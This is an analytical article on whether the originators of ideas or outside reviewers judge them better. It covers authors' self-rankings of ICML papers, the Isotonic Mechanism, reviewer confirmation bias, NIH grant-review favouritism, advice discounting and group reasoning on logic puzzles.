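The researchers also gave the text of 263 pairs of accepted papers to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and asked it which paper in each pair was better. The papers it chose averaged 21.69 citations and the others 19.61. In the same pairs, the papers the authors chose averaged 27.00 and the others 13.82. This suggests that authors know something that isn't in the paper, or that a weak model can't find there, though a much stronger model might.

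Social scientists have produced a similar result over whole careers. According to *Assessing scientific output through self-evaluation* (2026), the three publications that researchers in four fields chose as their best had more citations than their average work, but only 40% of those choices were also among the researcher's three most cited. Whether 40% is better than chance depends on how much a researcher has published, since choosing at random would get 10% for somebody with 30 publications and 50% for somebody with six.

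### How favourites get promoted

Citations are a risky measure of who was right, because authors can influence them. An author who thinks one of her papers is the best will probably talk about it more and ask her students to extend it. Other researchers may then cite it because they have heard of it, so her ranking could predict citations even if she had picked her favourite at random.

Su and colleagues checked for some of this. After they excluded self-citations, favourites still had more citations. Authors had posted favourites and non-favourites online at about the same time, on average on 4 and 8 March 2023. In the two months after the conference opened, accepted favourites averaged 1.65 citations, compared with 0.69 for the accepted papers at the bottom of the rankings. The researchers argue that publicity at the conference can't explain such an early gap, because new papers citing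 the work usually take months to appear.

This rules out publicity at the conference itself, but authors had already had months to promote their papers. Over a quarter of submissions were online before the deadline, and more than half were online before the authors saw any reviews. Accepted favourites also had more GitHub stars, which show how many people have bookmarked a paper's code (an average of 755, compared with 347 for the others), but authors can promote code too. The citation counts exclude self-citations, which removes citations from the author's own follow-up work but not from the work of people she persuaded to read the paper.

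Promotion needn't explain much of the gap, and some of the promotion would itself come from good judgement, since authors have reason to spend more time on work that deserves it. A conference could measure the effect of promotion by collecting the rankings and then publicising some papers at random. If the authors' favourites did better only when the conference hadn't publicised the other papers, the rankings would mostly reflect how hard authors promoted each paper.

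### What happens when rankings count

ICML has started to use authors' rankings of their own papers to find papers that reviewers may have misjudged. The method, the *Isotonic Mechanism*, comes from *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*. It replaces the review scores with the closest set of scores that agrees with the author's ranking. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, give the example of four papers that reviewers scored 8, 7, 4 and 3. If the author thinks the third paper is better than the second, the mechanism gives both the average of their scores, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

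The researchers tested the mechanism on the 2023 rankings by using one review of each paper to predict the average of the others. Correcting the score with the authors' rankings reduced the mean squared error from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. The rankings helped even though the test assumes that the other reviewers are right, which should favour reviewers. But the comparison was with a single noisy review, which is easy to improve on.

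Authors surveyed in 2023 were told that their rankings would not affect any decision. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, doubt that authors would stay honest if the rankings mattered. A proof that authors do best by telling the truth assumes they rank their papers once, for a single conference. In practice they submit every year and can learn how to exploit the system. Wang and Shi would rather ask *reviewers* to rank the papers they read, which would also work for authors who submit only one paper.

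Other commentators pointed out that authors may want something other than an accurate score. Suppose a conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, and an author has papers scored 8 and 5. If she ranks them honestly, the scores stay the same and only the first is accepted. If she ranks the weaker paper higher, both scores become 6.5 and both papers are accepted. She might also favour a paper by a student who is about to look for a job.

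In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that these concerns are valid and that the mechanism can fail if authors have goals that the proof leaves out. They argue that using the rankings to direct attention, rather than to accept or reject papers, gives authors weaker and less predictable reasons to cheat. They also say that single-paper authors are less of a problem than they seem, because although only 24.3% of the 2023 authors had submitted more than one paper, 77.0% of the papers had at least one author who had.

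Ranking was optional at ICML 2026. The organisers told the senior reviewers in charge of each paper how far apart its adjusted and original scores were, but not which was higher. Those reviewers could then reread the reviews or ask for another. According to Su and colleagues' published study, the organisers flagged about 1,000 of about 26,600 submissions for high or very high disagreement.

The organisers also ran a randomised experiment and expected to report on it later in 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. It should show how much the length of an author's ranking matters. Judging whether authors or reviewers were right about the flagged papers would require checking whether the extra reviews agreed more with the author's ranking or with the original scores. An independent team would be better placed to do this, because Weijie Su devised the mechanism, co-wrote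 the studies that support it and was ICML's Integrity Chair in 2026.

### Which judge to ask

An outsider is better at estimating the chance that an idea will succeed, provided he starts from how often similar ideas have succeeded. NeurIPS authors had that figure and still gave much higher estimates. But outsiders don't automatically use it either. Koehler and Harvey's outsiders had no success rate to go by, and they were at least as overconfident about dates as the owners. An investor who has heard ten good pitches in a row may do no better than the founders unless he looks up how many such companies survive.

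The owner is the better judge of which of her own ideas is the most promising, especially if she has worked on them for months and the outsider has only an afternoon. This advantage doesn't extend to comparing her idea with a colleague's, because she tends to overrate her own. For that comparison, Berg's study suggests asking a third person who creates the same kind of thing.

How the idea came about also matters. If an owner has just searched through many possible answers, she may remember the ones she nearly chose, and she can judge her answer better than someone who sees only the result. If she picked the most promising of a few options that everyone can see, she probably picked one that she had overestimated, and an outsider can correct for that if he makes his own estimate before he hears hers.

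Owners' judgements are probably also less reliable when something depends on them. Authors in both surveys answered confidentially, knowing that their answers would not affect their papers. An inventor asking for money has a reason to say that her device will work, whatever she privately thinks. Asking her which two of her five devices to fund would give her less room to exaggerate, since she can't choose them all.

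## Whether outside judges share the bias

Outsiders already have beliefs when they hear about an idea, and they may favour those beliefs as much as owners favour theirs. An investor who thinks that water filters never make money will probably look hard for faults in an inventor's filter and accept weak reasons for turning it down. So if confirmation bias makes owners likely to keep bad ideas too long, it should also make outsiders likely to reject good ones unfairly. Anyone who wants outsiders to decide has to show either that they are less biased than owners or that their biases do less harm, perhaps because different outsiders are biased in different directions.

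### Reviewers who dislike a result

Journal reviewers are a good test case because they are outsiders who are supposed to judge other people's work fairly. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a made-up manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists often recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, and their critics had argued that children lose interest once the rewards stop. The manuscript described an experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

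All reviewers read the same introduction and methods. Some then read results that supported the behaviourists, some read results with the rewarded and unrewarded children swapped, and some read no results. Mahoney received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
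| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers who pointed out an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The error was an accident. The manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Mahoney's percentages imply that 3 of the 12 reviewers who read welcome results mentioned it, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. (Reviewers who saw no results had less chance to notice, because they didn't see the table listing 12 children.)

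Reviewers who disliked the result were much better at finding a real fault, but they also gave identical methods lower marks. An editor who relied on hostile reviewers would learn of more errors but also reject more sound papers. Two other groups reviewed manuscripts with ambiguous results, and their recommendations were the harshest (0.5 and 1.4), whichever side the discussion section took.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, warns against reading too much into these numbers. Each group had so few reviewers that a few unusually strict ones could have produced much of the difference. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for, so some may have liked the "unwelcome" results. The reviewers expected their agreement with one another to be about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, but it ranged from −0.07 to 0.30.

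In a larger experiment with similar results, described in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the trial found a difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version that reported a difference, gave its methods higher scores, and found fewer errors in it. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results?* describes a later preregistered field experiment in which reviewers also preferred significant results, though not by a huge margin. Earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger effects.

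A preference for positive findings differs from the preference Mahoney studied, since a reviewer can find a null result dull without having any opinion about the treatment. It may cause authors more trouble, because an editor can balance a behaviourist against a critic of behaviourism, but adding reviewers won't help if nearly all of them prefer positive findings.

### Sceptics and believers

Jonathan Koehler (not the Koehler who worked with Harvey) came closer to comparing an idea's supporters with its critics. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes his 1993 study, in which he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study supposed powers such as telepathy, and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. They evaluated an imaginary experiment in which one person tried to send information to another by telepathy. Koehler varied whether the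 experiment worked and how well its designers had guarded against mistakes, for instance by separating the sender from the receiver.

Both groups gave higher ratings to a study whose result agreed with their beliefs. The effect was slightly larger among the sceptics than the parapsychologists, though the difference was marginally significant (*p* < 0.10). Koehler also invited written comments. Most were negative, and the well-designed study did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed one.

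The sceptics had built no theory of telepathy, but the result influenced them at least as much as it influenced people whose careers depended on the subject. This is some evidence against the view that distance from an idea makes a fairer judge, but it doesn't prove the sceptics were unfair. Even a fair judge should trust a study less if its result surprises him, as in the example of the woman reading about capital punishment. On the same assumptions about how reliable studies are, a sceptic who gives telepathy a 1% chance should think a study has a 64% chance of being sound if it finds nothing and 18% if it finds telepathy. A believer who gives telepathy a 90% chance should put those figures at 26% and 62%. The sceptic should react more strongly to the result because he is surer of his view.

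The harm this does depends on whether the judge's belief was right. If telepathy doesn't exist, sceptics lose almost nothing by being suspicious of evidence for it. The same suspicion could cost an investor money if he is just as sure, on much weaker grounds, that a new kind of filter can't work. So an outsider can have confirmation bias and still judge well, but only if his expectations are well founded.

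Even a casual expectation can affect a judgement. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to guess what a study would find before they read a report of it. When the findings matched their guess, people rated the study's methods more highly and its results as more important and interesting.

### Grant reviewers who know the field

An outsider who knows enough to judge a specialised idea often works on something similar, and so has a stake in it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this trade-off between expertise and bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's biomedical research and has committees of scientists score the applications. Li quotes one reviewer, a specialist in neurotoxicology, who admitted to thinking, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're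 not doing interesting science".

Separating bias from expertise is hard because both can make a reviewer favour a colleague's application. Li (2013) explains her method in an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which covers almost 100,000 applications:

1. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if he had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.
2. Good scientists get cited more, so related applicants might simply be better. To deal with this, she used the fact that NIH committees have "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. The two kinds have similar qualifications, but permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting whom equal numbers of members had cited, but different numbers of permanent members.
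3. She needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research, so they publish it anyway. She matched the titles of applications with the applicants' later papers and counted citations, using only papers that came out too soon for the grant money to have affected them.

Bias and expertise should then leave different marks. A biased reviewer helps every related applicant, good or bad. A better-informed reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. With invented numbers, the chances of funding might look like this:

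| Influential reviewer | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the applicant | 15% | 25% |
| Related, and only biased | 20% | 30% |
| Related, and only better informed | 10% | 30% |
| Related, and both | 15% | 35% |

Li found that each extra permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But funding decisions also followed quality more closely for these applicants, with a correlation over 50% higher than for others.

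The related reviewers' net benefit was small. Li estimated in the draft that treating related applicants like everyone else would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%, and concluded in the published paper that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the loss as about 3% and reports Li's warning that favouritism towards familiar subfields may discourage newcomers. Citations are also an imperfect measure here, because reviewers who favoured fashionable topics would look like good judges of quality.

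Reviewers can be harsher on work close to their own. In a 2016 experiment, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned proposals in a competition for small grants on endocrine disease to reviewers, hid the authors' names, and measured how close each reviewer's publications were to the proposal's subject. The closest reviewers scored a proposal nearly a point lower than the most distant ones did, a large gap given that scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of 1.7. They think closer experts notice more flaws.

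The two results may be compatible. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and had cited them, which often means they approved of the applicants' work, while the reviewers in the 2016 experiment knew only the subject. If that explains the difference, hiding the owner's name might remove some favouritism while keeping the expertise, although reviewers in a small field can often guess the name.

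The 2016 experiment also offers some support for the complaint that outsiders reject new ideas. Modestly novel proposals scored better, but scores fell sharply for the most novel ones, and reviewers close to the subject were no more welcoming than distant ones. However, the most novel proposals may have been worse, since researchers can't change how novel a proposal is without changing it in other ways.

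### Giving too little weight to other people's estimates

The people who estimated life expectancy in Trouche and colleagues' experiments gave too little weight to advice and stayed too close to their own first answers. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger had already found in 2000 that people discount advice in this way. They attributed this to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

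The cost in accuracy follows from a short calculation. If *w* is the weight a person gives to the advice, and the two estimates err independently with no systematic bias, then

mean squared error = (1 − *w*)² × own squared error + *w*² × adviser's squared error

Trouche and colleagues' participants gave ordinary advice a weight of about 0.2. The table sets a person's own squared error at 100 and compares the results of advice from two kinds of adviser.

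| Weight given to advice | Adviser is equally accurate | Adviser's typical error is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 20 |

Someone who gives an equally good adviser's opinion a weight of 0.2 still gets about two-thirds of the possible improvement, but with a much better adviser she gets less than half. That weight would be exactly right if the adviser's typical error were twice hers. This may be true of an inventor and a passing acquaintance, but it is less likely for two strangers guessing life expectancy.

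Outside judges can show confirmation bias as easily as people judging their own ideas. A reviewer who has written a harsh report probably gives too little weight to the author's reply. A third person could avoid both biases by averaging the estimates of the outside judge and the person who had the idea, since neither would then have to be persuaded.

### Who thinks outsiders are needed

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the term *bias blind spot* for people's tendency to readily see biases in others but deny having them. They trace it partly to people's assumption that they see the world as it is. When somebody with the same information disagrees, a person who assumes this will look for whatever is distorting the other person's view.

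Introspection adds to the problem by falsely reassuring people that they are unbiased. Pronin and colleagues give the example of someone who wonders whether a coworker's warmth is clouding his judgement of her sales plan. He searches his thoughts and finds only sensible reasons for liking the plan, because people usually can't notice a bias by examining their thoughts. He takes this as evidence that he is unbiased, though he wouldn't accept the same assurance from anyone else. The owner of an idea who honestly checks herself for bias will therefore tend to find none, and so will a reviewer who rejects the idea.

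Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, tested this without asking anyone directly about bias. They gave 1,014 people 16 everyday situations. In one, a professor assesses a job candidate whom the professor knows and likes, and who has published about as much as everyone else in the department. Half of the participants predicted how they would rate the candidate, and half predicted how a professor called Nancy would. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers mean that earlier opinions sway the judgement, predictions across all situations averaged 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for oneself (*d* = 0.43).

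Wang and Jeon assigned people to the two groups at random, so accurate predictions would have given roughly equal averages. The averages differed, but the gap doesn't show which one was wrong. People may not see their own bias, or they may overestimate everyone else's, in which case outsiders are less necessary than people think.

The gap was wider among people who believed strongly that myside bias is common. Reading about confirmation bias may therefore make people quicker to say that others need an outside judge for their ideas, but no readier to ask for one themselves. Wang and Jeon found that the gap disappeared, at least in imaginary situations, when people predicted their own reactions and other people's side by side.

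### What discussion adds

An owner who has only missed some objections needs critics, whereas an owner who judges objections badly may need somebody else to decide.

The best evidence that critics help comes from groups solving logic problems. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave 143 undergraduates Wason's selection task, the four-card puzzle about vowels and even numbers. Only 9% of the 32 students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

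Some of this gain could come from group size alone. If 3 students in 32 can solve the problem alone, a group of five or six has a 39% to 45% chance of including at least one who can. That is well short of 75%, so some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But a sample of 32 gives only a rough estimate. If the true figure for individuals were 20%, then 67% to 74% of groups would include someone who could solve the problem, which would explain nearly all of the result.

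The answer to this puzzle is hard to find but easy to recognise. A student who wants to turn over the 4 can see her mistake once another student points out that a consonant on the back wouldn't break the rule, while a vowel on the back of the 7 would. The objection comes from someone else, but she judges it herself and gives up her own answer.

In 2014, Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether groups instead follow whoever sounds most certain. They gave people arguments against their own answers to such problems. Many people who were wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In group discussions, a member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when somebody else was more confident. The same was true of ten-year-olds. Mercier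 adds that people who have heard counterarguments in a discussion sometimes reason in a more balanced way when alone again.

So on problems where somebody can demonstrate the right answer, people judge objections to their own ideas well once they hear them. These experiments give a good reason to make the owner of an idea listen to people who disagree, but no reason to take the decision away from her.

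### Objections to real work

Reviewers of scientific papers also find faults, but each one misses most of them. In a 1998 experiment that Boudreau reviews, Baxt and colleagues sent a fake study of a migraine treatment to reviewers for a medical journal. The study contained 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. The 203 people who sent in reviews failed to mention 68% of the major errors on average, yet only 15 recommended accepting the paper. If each reviewer had an independent 32% chance of mentioning any given major error, three reviewers would together catch about 69% of them. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

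Authors can also use reviewers' objections to improve their papers. Cobo and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned papers at a Spanish medical journal to ordinary review, with or without an added statistician, and also gave some reviewers a checklist. Of the 115 papers they analysed, those with a statistician improved by 5.5 points more on average on a measure of how well they reported their research. The checklist made almost no difference. The statistician's effect was small, given that papers started at about 84 points and varied widely, and some of it may have come from having an extra reviewer of any kind. But the journal rejected only 16 of these papers, so the statistician mostly helped authors to repair their work.

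Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025) added librarians to the review of papers at three medical journals and found no significant improvement in how the revised papers reported their literature searches. But editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject a paper after its first review if a librarian had been invited to review it. The librarians' objections seem to have affected the editors' decisions more than the authors' revisions, though the weakest papers may have dropped out before anyone could measure an improvement.

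Logic problems are a poor guide to ideas whose merits nobody can demonstrate, such as whether a company will succeed or a line of research will matter. A critic may have a sound objection to an idea and still be wrong about whether to pursue it. Boudreau concludes that peer review is more reliable for filtering out unacceptable work than for ranking good work. Two sets of reviewers who scored the same proposals to the US National Science Foundation agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.66. But reviewers hardly agreed when researchers asked them to score 25 proposals that NIH had already funded. Someone with several good ideas may therefore learn more by asking outsiders what could go wrong with each one than by asking which is best.
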